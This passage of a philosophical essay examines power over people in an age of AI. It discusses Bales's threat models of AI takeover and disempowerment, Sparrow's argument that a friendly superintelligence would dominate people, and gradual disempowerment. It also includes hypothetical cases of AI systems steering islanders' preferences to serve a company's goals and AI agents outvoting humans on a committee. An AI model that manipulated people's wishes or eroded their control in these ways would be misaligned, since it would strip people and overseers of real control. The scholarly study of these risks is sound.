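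Whether incapacitation and disenfranchisement would follow depends largely on how ambitious the systems' goals are. A stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of deciding within the next minute whether to buy a particular share, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, by any means and for ever. With the narrow goal, it would have little reason to interfere with people's daily lives and no reason to take charge of civilisation. With the broad goal, it might try to get as much work out of people as it could, and might treat even a small nuisance from them as worth eliminating. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such broad goals.

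This argument depends on AI systems being neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system couldn't get power over people. A very strong one could do any job better than a person and would face no threat from human resistance, so it would have little reason to control anyone. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves fairly smoothly, it should pass through that zone. But any system able to control people might already be too capable to need them, in which case the zone doesn't exist.

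The argument is also strongest if force works better than trade, and Bales doubts that it always would. Countries sometimes go to war for what others produce, but they often prefer to buy it, because war is expensive even for the winner. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation. People might try to switch it off, with the help of any AI systems they still controlled, or ally with one of its rivals.

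Bales cites an economic study according to which trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. He takes this to suggest that trade would do most to keep the peace in a world with a single advanced AI system. If that is right, people in a world with several competing systems would have more possible allies, but trade would protect them less.

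Trade does not rule out power over people. Bales mentions critics who say that lenders such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, or China with its Belt and Road investments, use economic ties to control poorer countries. Nobody forced Ines either. She signed up for a service, and the power over her came with it. So the point about trade weakens the case for a violent takeover more than the case for power over people. But as Bales says, anyone who relies on economic power has to explain how the economic relationship would disempower people.

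The second repair does not require AI systems to have any power over people beforehand. Bales argues that gaining or using power-to can itself take things away from others. A company that invents a better mining technique can increase the supply of metal for everyone, but if there is only one easily reached deposit, whoever takes it leaves less for the rest. An AI system with an unlimited appetite for land, energy and materials could leave people without what they need for decent lives. It could do this without giving anyone an order. It would not have to be in the Goldilocks zone either, because the people it deprived could be of no use to it and no threat.

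In the oddest of Bales's cases, people keep the Earth and live well on it, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone out of some concern for people, or because people had weapons that made it too dangerous to attack. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement, since humanity has no say in most of what happens to civilisation, but he isn't sure that it amounts to disempowerment. People's abilities might not have fallen at all. They never had any influence over the far side of the galaxy, so they have lost something only by comparison with what they would otherwise have had. This baseline differs from the one in the first version of Ines's case, where the analyst compared what she could do before and after.

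Bales ends with ten claims that bear on how likely the worst outcomes are. Some concern the AI systems' goals, such as whether they will be broad and whether people will be able to control them. Others concern the systems' means, including whether the systems will be more numerous and more capable than people, and whether people will hand over power voluntarily. The rest concern circumstances, such as whether there is a Goldilocks zone and whether force has advantages. Radical disempowerment does not require all ten claims to be true, and would not be certain even if they were. Bales thinks the case is fairly strong given the assumptions of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI. However, he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and is himself sceptical about takeover.

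### Why Lazar treats power over people separately

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) discusses power that people already exercise through AI, such as deciding who gets a loan or whose posts appear in a feed. He accepts that AI also adds to power-to. An image generator lets people who can't draw make attractive pictures, and language models may give professional advice to people who could never afford it. But he thinks philosophers can treat such gains as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share benefits and burdens. It is generally good for people to be able to do more things that are harmless. The remaining questions are who gets the new abilities, how to keep people from using them for harm, and what happens to those who lose by them, such as illustrators.

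Lazar argues that power over people raises objections that don't depend on what anyone uses it for. It can threaten individual freedom. It is in tension with social equality because one party can shape the other's life but not vice versa, however kindly the first behaves. And it can undermine collective self-determination if the people who set the terms on which a society lives are not acting on its behalf. Good results might outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks the objections are fully answered only if the right people use the power, in the right way and for the right ends.

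Lazar's best example is from the COVID-19 pandemic. Public health officials wanted phones to help trace the contacts of infected people, and the apps worked well only with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had designed. The two companies chose a decentralised version, which protected people's privacy but couldn't support human contact tracers. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made the decision, not two companies.

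Ines's case helps explain why he separates the two subjects. Suppose 10,000 exporters use the same system, and each can sell in 64 countries with it and 8 without it. If we consider only the exporters' abilities, the distribution is very fair, since they all have the same abilities and more than before. But one company may now be able to decide which of them stays in business. An ability theorist can reply that the company should be counted too, and that the distribution will then look very unequal. This is correct, but the inequality would remain however many more countries the exporters could sell in.

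The subjects are harder to separate when a single system both adds to people's abilities and creates power over them. Lazar says that people can exercise power by creating options as well as by removing them. The company shapes what Ines does when it opens Peru to her, just as it would if it closed Peru again. A theorist of distributive justice therefore has to decide whether her share is the 64 countries she can reach with permission or the 8 she can reach without it, which requires looking at who has power over her.

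Lazar measures the moral importance of power over people in three ways. *Degree* is how large and how reliable the power's effects on a person are. In his example of a car lease, the lender's software disables the car as soon as the driver misses a payment. The penalty may be no harsher than when the lender had to send a debt collector, but it is now almost certain, so the lender has more power. *Scope* is how much of a person's life the power covers. The company's power over Ines is high in degree but narrow in scope, since it concerns only her exports. *Concentration* is how many people are subject to the same power-holder. Lazar's example is the firm behind COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The firm's chief executive could affect thousands of cases in different jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously,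 no single person could do this except through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

Lazar points out that a very small degree of power over each of many people can amount to a large power over all of them together. Dahl's measure, M, can show how large. Suppose a million people vote independently in an election between two candidates, and a recommender system raises each voter's chance of choosing the first candidate from 50% to 50.2%. M for each voter is only 0.502 − 0.500 = 0.002. But the first candidate can now expect 502,000 votes, with a typical variation of only about 500 either way, so her chance of winning rises from about a half to almost one. M for the result of the election is therefore close to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and real voters influence one another, but an analyst who looked only for a sizeable effect on individuals would miss this power.

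### Does the system have the power, or the people who run it?

Lazar offers a rough test for who has power over Ines. An AI system very probably has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. A program that applies fixed rules is only a tool, and the people who put it in place have the power. If a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to control effectively, then perhaps the system itself has power. Lazar stresses that this requires only a modest kind of agency, so a system can pass the test without being conscious or morally responsible for anything.

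Lazar also gives the best statement of the opposing answer, that the power always belongs to whoever runs the system. In *Lecture I*, on how algorithms govern social life, Lazar (2024) writes that self-interested people design and deploy these systems to achieve their own goals, and that saying such a system exercises power over its users generally just means that it enables those people to do so. He allows for exceptions, and adds in a note that a person's relations with a bot are "thus far" reducible to relations with the people behind it, although generative AI may change this.

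The two texts do not fit together easily. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar calls ChatGPT and Claude pretty clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, while the lecture lists both among the systems to which the general rule applies. One way to reconcile them is to ask, as Dahl would, what the power is over. The company that runs Ines's system decides which countries it covers and what it costs, and can change either at any time. But nobody at the company chooses what the system tells her about the market for goat's cheese. If its advice leads her to give up on Norway, and nobody was able to check it, the company may have power over what she pays while the system has some power over her plans.

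In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and argue that some AI systems are already a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. They compare this to how courts and officials came to treat companies as actors without believing that companies have souls. On their test, something is an actor if others have to adapt their behaviour to it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily get round it. They think a fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze an account passes, but a market fails because it is only the combined result of what many separate participants do.

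A traffic light seems to pass Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' test too. Drivers adapt to it, treat red as an instruction to stop, and can't easily get round it. It also has the clear boundaries and distinct outputs that they say markets lack. But it would be strange to say that the light has power over drivers when the city's engineers can reprogram it. The test is good for identifying where people are subject to power, but not for identifying whose power it is. Lazar's test handles the light better because it takes into account whether some other agent has effective control.

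Much then depends on what counts as effective control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override a system isn't enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. Legislators keep some control over an independent central bank because they can change its mandate, and occasionally do. Suppose the company could stop its system from refusing Ines only by shutting down the whole service, which would cut off the other 9,999 exporters and ruin the company. In Morriss's terms, the company has the ability to overrule the system, because it knows how to shut the service down, but it would be a stretch to say that it has the ableness to do so in this case.

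According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, this kind of dependence tends to grow. Once an organisation adopts an AI system, it redesigns its procedures around the system's output, its staff learn to work with the system, and it builds other software that depends on it. A company could thus start with effective control and gradually lose it without anyone changing the rules about who is in charge.

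An analyst could test who has the power by having the company tell the system to serve Ines. If the refusals stop, the company had the power. If they continue and the company can't stop them in time to help her, the system has power over her by Lazar's test. If the company can stop them only with enormous effort or sacrifice, the answer is somewhere in between, and it makes more sense to report what stopping them took than to insist on a single power-holder.

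The difference matters a lot to Ines in practice. She can sue a company, complain about it to a regulator, or vote for someone who promises to break it up, but these remedies help her much less if the company can't control the system.

Who holds the power to cut Ines off also affects what goes into a ledger of human abilities. If the system holds it, it isn't a human ability and is left out. If the company's managers hold it, it has to be included as a third gain. The ledger would then show that people can sell cheese in more countries and that some people can stop others from doing so. Either way, the ledger won't show that Ines has come under someone's power unless the analyst keeps a separate page for each person and notes who can interfere with whom.

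### Sparrow on power that nobody uses

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, would say that the system may dominate Ines even if it never refuses her anything. His paper is about superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in almost every kind of thinking. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have taken this as a reason to ensure that such an AI would be friendly, but Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if it were.

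He relies on Pettit's definition, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. Under this definition, a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good still dominates them, because he could do otherwise and they couldn't stop him.

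Sparrow considers an AI that would ask people what they wanted before acting, much as a government department carries out the decisions of a parliament. He replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and if they aren't convinced, they must be able to check its power and ultimately overthrow it. People might be unable to overthrow a superintelligence even if it consulted them.

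Sparrow holds that even if designers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never want to harm anyone, people would remain dominated as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits. In his view, only an AI incapable of acting against people's interests would leave them free, but he doubts that anyone could build one and worries that it might be stuck with a mistaken idea of those interests. He also uses Pettit's eyeball test, on which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He thinks nobody could do this with a superintelligence, and that people would instead try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. Sparrow concludes that there is strong reason to halt research that might lead to such an AI, although he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should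 accept the status of pets.

Ability theorists such as Morriss and Dowding also hold that people have powers they never use, so they would agree that a friendly superintelligence had power over people. Sparrow further claims that this power makes people unfree no matter how it is used. Bales mostly sets unused power aside because he thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would have it if they became as powerful as he assumes. His point about the Goldilocks zone should therefore not reassure anyone who agrees with Sparrow, because a system too capable to want anything from people might never trouble them but could still do as it liked with them.

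One could reply to Sparrow that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. Lazar mentions a conception of this kind. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system will refuse Ines in a given year. She can then expect to be able to sell in 0.99 × 64 + 0.01 × 8 = 63.44 countries, far more than the 4 she had when nobody could interfere. The risk of refusal lowers the expected number by only 0.56, which seems too small a loss to object to.

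But the chance of refusal may be low because Ines acts to keep it low. As *Digital Domination* (2025) points out, a slave whose master never interferes will still follow the master's wishes if he expects the master to step in otherwise. If Ines has decided not to publish her complaint about the company's prices, then the 1% partly reflects her caution. The appeal to probability is much more convincing if the figure stays at 1% when she says whatever she likes. To tell which is true, an analyst has to find out what she would do if she weren't worried about a refusal.

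*Digital Domination* also says that Ines would be free if she had what Pettit calls "antipower", or power over those who govern her life. If the exporters could dismiss the company's directors, for example, she would have some control over the people who control her. This could work well if the company really controls the system, but it would be less useful against a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* observes that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but that reform has no clear target when the domination comes from the gap in capability itself. Pettit did not design his theory to explain how people could contest the decisions of something that outperforms them so far.

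In another reply to Sparrow, *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. Luck points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God. People couldn't control whether a perfectly good, all-powerful God interfered in their choices, and they couldn't overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many people to find that hard to accept, and he proposes that they reject Sparrow's starting point. He suggests that we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us for the right reasons.

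To support this, he imagines that humanity has become rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI, and decides to protect its luxuries by attacking every alien civilisation that might become a rival. The attack goes ahead if the AI can't act against human interests, but if it can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He also cites the political philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't bring up children well without some power to dominate them, and so should aim to dominate them as little as possible.

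Luck's story shows that it can be good to have someone who can stop you. But it doesn't count against Sparrow's claim that power dominates people even when it isn't used. Luck accepts that claim, and Sparrow had already allowed that domination is sometimes worth accepting. The comparison with parents is also less reassuring than it looks, because children grow up, and until they do, relatives, teachers and courts can intervene if their parents mistreat them. Luck acknowledges that children differ from adults in ways that matter here, and he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. If people built one and then found that it was the wrong kind, they would have no way to remove it.

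## When people are well served: power or luck?

People who got what they wanted from a friendly AI would have little reason to try to remove it, so they might never find out that they couldn't. It isn't obvious whether they would be powerful or only lucky. Brian Barry's 1980 essay on this choice is titled "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?"

### Getting your way and making a difference

Barry starts from two definitions, which Lukes and Haglund quote. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. Together they make up success, the chance that someone who tries gets what she wants:

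success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose 40,000 people live on an island where a council used to make 100 decisions a year about things like ferries, clinics and school places. Without any campaigning, the council did what most islanders wanted in 50 of these decisions. By campaigning, the islanders could raise this to 70. They now leave the decisions to AI systems, which do what most islanders want in 95 out of 100, whether or not anyone campaigns.

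| | Under the council | Under the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Decisiveness | 0.20 | 0 |
| Success | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The islanders get their way more often, but they no longer bring about 20 outcomes a year by campaigning, as they used to. An ability theorist can therefore report a loss of control without relying on the relational view, whereas a satisfaction survey would record only the rise in satisfaction.

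Decisiveness is a poor measure of control on its own, though, because it can't be greater than 1 minus luck. Suppose a neighbouring island has equally good systems, but its people can overrule them whenever they like. Their luck is also 0.95, so trying can add at most 0.05. The two islands therefore score almost the same for decisiveness, 0 and 0.05, even though only the neighbouring island's people can overrule their systems.

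Barry avoids this problem by counting an actor as more powerful if she would still be decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people. Lukes and Haglund illustrate this by supposing that Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do. That would make Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

*Power to and power over* notes that Dowding adopted Barry's definition of luck. Dowding's own definition of power, which gave Ruth her 3/4, likewise varies what everyone else prefers. Applying that test to the islands means supposing that the systems, or the company that runs them, came to oppose the islanders on all 100 matters. The first island would then get its way on none of them, and the neighbouring island would get its way on all of them.

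Luck is easy to mistake for power when people take part in a decision without affecting it. Suppose the systems ask the islanders to vote on every plan and then carry out the same plan regardless. A woman who votes yes and sees the plan go ahead has got what she tried to get. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, complain that Barry's wording makes someone like her seem decisive. They call her good fortune "action luck", because she acted but her action changed nothing. They call it "brute good luck" when someone gets what they want without acting at all, as when a seagull drops a diamond in the lap of a sunbather who longs to be rich. The islanders' votes turn brute good luck into action luck, which probably feels more like power but gives them no more control.

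In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) applied Barry's question to the European Parliament by comparing what it wanted from legislation with what it got. A close match could be due to the Parliament's power or to other institutions wanting similar things. Using models of EU lawmaking, they found that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, which requires both it and the Council to agree, but had also been lucky.

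### Luck that lasts

Some people stay lucky for decades because of how their society is structured. Dowding calls this systematic luck, which means they get what they want without having to act. In his interview with Boag, he gives the example of British farmers after the Second World War. They made up about 2% of voters and weren't particularly concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet governments of both main parties often did what farmers wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government and the farmers had the same interests. Dowding also mentions finance capitalists, who can intervene in politics but mostly don't need to.

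Dowding distinguishes power from luck by asking whether a group could respond if someone challenged its interests, since only a powerful group can. By this test, the people of the first island are systematically lucky, while their neighbours are powerful as well as lucky. He also warns against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them from getting what they want.

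Lukes and Haglund reply that luck explains nothing, because the word usually means chance or fate, and neither can explain why the same people keep winning. They point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income differently from other capitalist countries because of political choices, and argue that calling capitalists lucky hides those choices. They also argue that people can exercise power without trying to. Politicians' chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave, so capitalists constrain governments just by doing business as usual.

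Dowding told Boag that luck isn't only chance. Most people would say that someone who wins $1 million at odds of 1,000 to 1 is luckier than someone who wins $1,000 at 10 million to 1. He agrees with Lukes that privilege reproduces itself, but he thinks that stopping it requires different measures depending on whether people are acting to keep it going.

This is a good reason to have two terms, but it doesn't show that only one of them describes power. Barry himself disagreed with Dowding about capitalists. In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), Barry argued that the reasons for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would also show that voters have none. After Dowding criticised that article, Barry replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) that only arbitrary limits on the concept of power could exclude what capitalists have.

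Lukes and Haglund's point about history also matters for the island. Perhaps the islanders voted ten years ago to make the company serve their wishes, and could vote again if it stopped. Their good fortune would then come from a power they still have. Or perhaps the company chose to please them because it wanted the contract, and they can no longer end it. Services and satisfaction could be identical in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at the present year could not tell them apart.

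### Abizadeh's three tests

In his 2025 article, Abizadeh argues that people can have power even over outcomes they do nothing to bring about. The almsgiver who was robbed failed what Abizadeh calls the welcome test, because he didn't favour the outcome. Ordinary power, which he calls agential, has to pass two more tests. Under the intentional action test, the outcome must come about through something the agent does intentionally. Under the linkage test, the agent's favouring the outcome must help explain the intention with which she acts.

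Abizadeh illustrates the linkage test with a film mogul who uses his hold over women's careers to coerce them into sex. Without his intending it, people on set become afraid to question his artistic judgement, and he eventually goes to prison. Abizadeh thinks the mogul exercised power in producing the deference, because he liked it, and liked it because of the same general preference for subordinating women that led him to prey on them. He also caused his own imprisonment, but he didn't exercise power in doing so, since he didn't want it.

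The link between an agent's preferences and the effects of his actions can be looser than this. Abizadeh imagines a tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's instructions and is indifferent to what happens to his subjects. The tyrant still exercises immense power over them, because he favours his actions having whatever effects they have, and this preference helps explain why he acts.

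Elicitory power has to pass only the welcome test. Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose men understand his aims so well that he rarely has to say anything. When a police officer starts to build a case against him, they kill the officer before the godfather has heard of the threat. The godfather did nothing, so he fails the intentional action test. But Abizadeh thinks the officer's death was due to the godfather's power, since his men would have tried to give him whatever he wanted.

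One might object that this is ordinary power, because the men fear what the godfather would do if they failed him. Abizadeh replies that they would serve him just as well if they wrongly believed he could take revenge. He also describes two godfathers whom nobody fears. One is a figurehead whose men carry out his wishes because they need some way to coordinate and would fall to rival gangs without him. The other is old and bedridden. His rivals are dead, and his men serve him because they can no longer imagine any other life.

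Abizadeh separates power from mere benefit by asking whether the outcome would change if the agent's wishes did, which is the forward-looking form of the welcome test. His example is a water system that needs no maintenance in his lifetime. He benefits from it every day, but if he came to prefer kombucha, the pipes would still supply water, so he has no elicitory power over what comes out of the tap.

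Abizadeh's forward-looking test varies what the agent wants and holds other people's dispositions fixed, whereas Dowding's varies what other people want and holds the agent's wishes fixed. The bedridden godfather passes Abizadeh's test, because his men would have spared the officer if he had wanted them to. He fails Dowding's, because he could do nothing if his men turned against him. He has some power, but it would not withstand opposition, and human control requires power that would.

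### If the islanders changed their minds

On the first island, the last ferry leaves at 8 p.m., which suits most people because they like quiet nights. To apply Abizadeh's test, suppose they came to prefer ferries until midnight.

If the systems track what people want and would change the timetable to match, the islanders have elicitory power over the ferries, even though no single islander's wish would decide the timetable. Abizadeh describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff when any two would have been strong enough. None of the three was necessary, yet each helped to cause the victim's death. Likewise, if 30,000 islanders want late ferries and the systems respond to a majority, each of those islanders contributes to the result.

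The systems might follow the islanders' wishes about ferries, clinics and schools, but not a wish to hand these decisions back to the council. The islanders would then have elicitory power over their services but no power over who runs them. A test of human control should include that wish, even if hardly anyone on the island has it now.

The islanders could have more than elicitory power without changing the timetable any more often. Abizadeh imagines a farmer who intends to use a rainmaking machine if the day stays dry. It rains, so she leaves the machine off, but Abizadeh thinks she still exercised power because she was making sure it would rain either way. Similarly, if the people of the neighbouring island check each timetable and are ready to overrule any they don't like, they exercise agential power even in years when they approve every timetable, so they can be well served and in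 control at the same time.

Now suppose that engineers on the first island fixed the timetable long ago to save fuel, and it happened to suit everyone. If the islanders came to want midnight ferries, the last boat would still leave at eight. Like the man with the water supply, they benefit from the arrangement without having power over it. In a survey, they would report being just as satisfied as islanders whose systems would respond to a change of mind. An analyst could check whether the service changed when the islanders' wishes changed in the past. If their wishes have never changed, they could ask for a midnight ferry for a month and see whether it runs.

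They may also be satisfied because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. Lukes and Haglund mention the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Islanders who know that the timetable will never change may gradually lose interest in evenings on the mainland. Their satisfaction would then result partly from their lack of power, so calling it luck would be misleading.

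One of Abizadeh's cases makes his test harder to apply. The owner of a small business can't leave the country for family reasons. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it didn't. If owners came to need better-educated workers, they would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes. The immobile owner's preferences have no effect on the tax rate. Abizadeh still says the owner has elicitory power, because his position leads him to want what the others want, and the tax rate changes with those preferences.

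Suppose the ferry systems respond only to opinion on the mainland, where people are in much the same position as the islanders and usually want the same things. By the same reasoning, the islanders have power over their timetable. This is too generous as a judgment of control. If the islanders alone changed their minds, the last ferry would still leave at eight, because the timetable never depended on them. Barry's word "luck" describes their position better than "power" does. Someone who uses the test to judge control should therefore imagine the islanders' wishes changing while everyone else's stay the same.

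### Where the wishes came from

In the last version of the story, most islanders used to want late ferries, which are expensive to run. The company told the systems to cut costs and keep people satisfied. For ten years, the systems have shown the islanders stories about drunken visitors and lost sleep, and very few about pleasant evenings in town. Most islanders now prefer quiet nights.

These islanders pass Abizadeh's test. If they came to want midnight ferries, the systems would provide them, since the company would rather pay for fuel than have dissatisfied customers. But they are unlikely to come to want them as long as the company doesn't, because the systems influence what they want. Let *s* be the timetable that suits the company, *w* the timetable the islanders want, and *o* the timetable that actually runs. Then:

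w = s and o = w, so o = s

The test checks only whether changing *w* by itself changes *o*, and it does. But changing *s* changes both *w* and *o*. The islanders' wishes determine the timetable roughly as a steering column, itself turned by the driver, determines where a car goes.

Dowding's test can miss this too. Suppose these islanders, like their neighbours, have the right to overrule the systems at any time. If the company came to oppose them and their wishes stayed the same, they would overrule the systems and win, so by Dowding's test they have power. But the company would use the systems to change their wishes, and the islanders would never want to use their right. They can therefore pass both tests without having any meaningful control over the timetable.

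To see what has gone wrong, we have to ask how the islanders came to want an early last ferry, which is the question behind Lukes's third dimension of power. Dowding's definition of social power is less helpful here because it is about changing people's incentives, and, as Lukes and Haglund point out, someone can also change the beliefs and desires that make an incentive attractive. As Lukes described the disagreement in 2021, when people subject to domination seem to accept it willingly, Dowding appeals to luck, while Lukes thinks the explanation is probably power.

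The ability view can account for this kind of power once someone has noticed it. Abizadeh observes that if an outcome depends on a person with elicitory power, anyone who cares about the outcome has a reason to shape that person's preferences. An analyst could therefore apply Abizadeh's test again, this time to the company. If the company came to favour midnight ferries, the islanders would come to want them and the ferries would run, so the company passes. But the islanders' result gives the analyst no reason to run this second test.

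One objection is that parents, friends and newspapers influence what everyone wants, and if that were enough to take away control, nobody would ever have had any. The islanders may like quiet nights simply because they are ten years older. Lukes and Haglund accept that power "always needs to be shown, not assumed", and they warn against blaming everything undesirable on the schemes of the powerful.

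A comparison could provide some of the evidence. Suppose 65% of the islanders wanted late ferries ten years ago and only 15% do now, while on a similar island without the systems the figure is still 65%. This would suggest that the systems changed people's minds, though possibly by giving them accurate information about noise. A longer history may also help. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of the Appalachians, where mine owners first won open conflicts with miners, then gained control of the agenda, and eventually met little opposition. A researcher who arrived at the end and asked only about current grievances might have concluded that the miners were content.

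The best evidence would be how the systems respond when people start to want something else. If a few islanders begin to talk about late ferries and the systems let the idea spread or die out on its merits, the systems' earlier influence looks more like ordinary persuasion. If the systems instead show those islanders and their friends more stories about drunks until the talk stops, they are preventing the change of mind that we imagine in Abizadeh's test. An auditor could tell which is happening from records of what the systems showed to whom, and when.

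## When control is lost and no one has gained it

An auditor studying the island could at least find a company that had gained what the islanders lost. The gradual disempowerment thesis describes a harder case, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, though perhaps no company, government or AI system set out to take it from them.

### How influence could drain away

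Kulveit and five colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that large institutions have served people as well as they have because economies, states and cultures couldn't thrive unless people took part in them. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers to cooperate. David Duvenaud, one of the six, argues that states that educated their citizens and gave them political power built more productive economies and better armies, so competition between states favoured democracy.

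AI could remove institutions' need for people. If AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work, and later at making decisions, producing art and keeping people company, managers and ministers will come under pressure to rely on people less, and those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. These changes reinforce one another, because firms that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them.

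Humans could lose control without any AI system seeking power at any stage. Kulveit and his colleagues don't think that making each system do what its designers intended would be enough to prevent this. They expect the loss to be global and permanent, think it could plausibly end in human extinction, and admit that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping it.

Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxing wages and what wage earners buy. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so the threat of one can make it change a policy. Twenty years later, it gets 95% of its revenue from AI companies, and AI systems run its offices. The law on strikes is the same, and just as many people are willing to stay at home, but a strike now costs the government 5% of its income. The workers can still strike, but they can no longer change a policy by striking.

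In Abizadeh's scheme, the workers used to be among X, the helpers the government relied on, and AI systems have taken their place. Part of the workers' power was that they could withdraw their help. On the ability view, losing that option easily counts as a loss of ableness, even though nobody has forbidden the workers anything.

It is harder to say who gained control than who lost it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while "actual power has migrated to optimization processes". An ability can end without passing to anything else, although the word "migrated" suggests that power lost in one place must turn up in another. When a bridge collapses, for example, the villagers lose their ability to cross the river, and nothing else gains it. Whether a loss of control is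 like this depends on what people could previously decide and on the rules for deciding it.

### Five people and six AI agents

Suppose five people run a housing association and decide everything by majority vote. As their work piles up, they add AI agents as voting members, two at a time, and approve each addition by a proper vote. Nobody may abstain. The last column of the table gives the chance that one person's vote decides the result if everyone else votes at random.

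| AI agents | Votes in all | Votes needed | What the five people can do without any agent's vote | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | Carry a motion with two of them against | 0.375 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Carry a motion with one of them against | 0.313 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | Carry a motion if all five agree | 0.273 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | Nothing | 0.246 |

One vote decides the result only when the others split evenly. On the original committee, the other four members can vote in 16 ways, and 6 of these are even splits, so the chance is 6/16. With eleven voters, the other ten can vote in 1,024 ways, of which 252 are even splits, so the chance is 252/1024.

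This figure falls a little at each step, but it doesn't measure human control. It would fall by the same amount if the six new members were people, and then people would still run the association. The fourth column is more informative. At first, the five can carry a motion even if two of them dissent, then only if no more than one does, then only if they are unanimous. After the last step, they can't carry a motion even when they all agree, including one to take the agents' votes away. They could still have passed that motion unanimously when the committee had four agents, but with six they need at least one agent's vote.

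How often this makes a difference depends on how the agents vote. If each agent votes as if by coin toss, all six will oppose a motion only once in 64 times, so five united people will get their way the other 63 times. If each agent independently opposes the humans 90% of the time, all six will do so with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the humans will win only 47% of the time. If the six are copies of one model that always vote alike, the humans win only when that model agrees with them. In each case the five can no longer get their way when all the agents oppose them, but in the first case this loss is very hard to notice because it rarely changes the result.

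### What happens to the lost ability

Suppose the five want to sell the association's garden. They have only five of the eleven votes, so the other six are enough to decide the motion. The same holds for any odd number of votes, n. A majority is (n + 1)/2, so a side that falls short has at most (n − 1)/2 votes, and everyone else has at least (n + 1)/2 between them. If one side can't carry the motion, the others together can therefore decide it.

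So power-to has a dual nature, in Bales's sense, when it concerns a single contested decision, though not in general. The agents might help the five repair twice as many roofs, which takes nothing from anybody. But the humans and the agents can't both have the ability to decide what happens to the garden despite the other's opposition.

The result also depends on the voting rule. If selling the garden took eight votes out of eleven, neither the five humans nor the six agents could sell it on their own, though either side could prevent a sale. As with the collapsed bridge, the humans would have lost an ability they had before, when three votes were enough to sell, and the agents would not have gained it.

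Even under simple majority rule, the side that gains may not be a single actor or a coordinated group. Suppose the six agents come from different suppliers, never communicate and disagree about most things. Each agent needs five other votes to carry a motion, just as each person does. None of the agents rules the committee, but the humans have lost their collective ability to decide.

Lazar distinguishes groups, which have an internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from aggregates, which are sets of individuals or groups, such as the users of Facebook. He thinks both can have power, so he could say that the six agents have power over the five people even if they never coordinate. But he also adopts Dahl's formula as a minimum, and it is hard to see how agents with no common aim and no way of forming one could get the committee to do anything in particular.

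In Morriss's terms, the six have the ability to run the association, since they could do so if they voted together, but as things stand they don't have the ableness. That could change without any of them seeking power, for example if they all switched to the same underlying model or one company bought all six suppliers. An analyst should therefore find out how often the agents vote alike, and why, as well as how many votes they have.

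### Can a structure have power?

Political theorists have long argued about power that no one obviously holds. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2008) debate the issue in a dialogue. They agree that power matters because it can limit people's freedom in ways that are not inevitable. But Lukes holds that only agents have power, while Hayward also finds it in social structures, such as laws, norms and the division of a city into separate municipalities.

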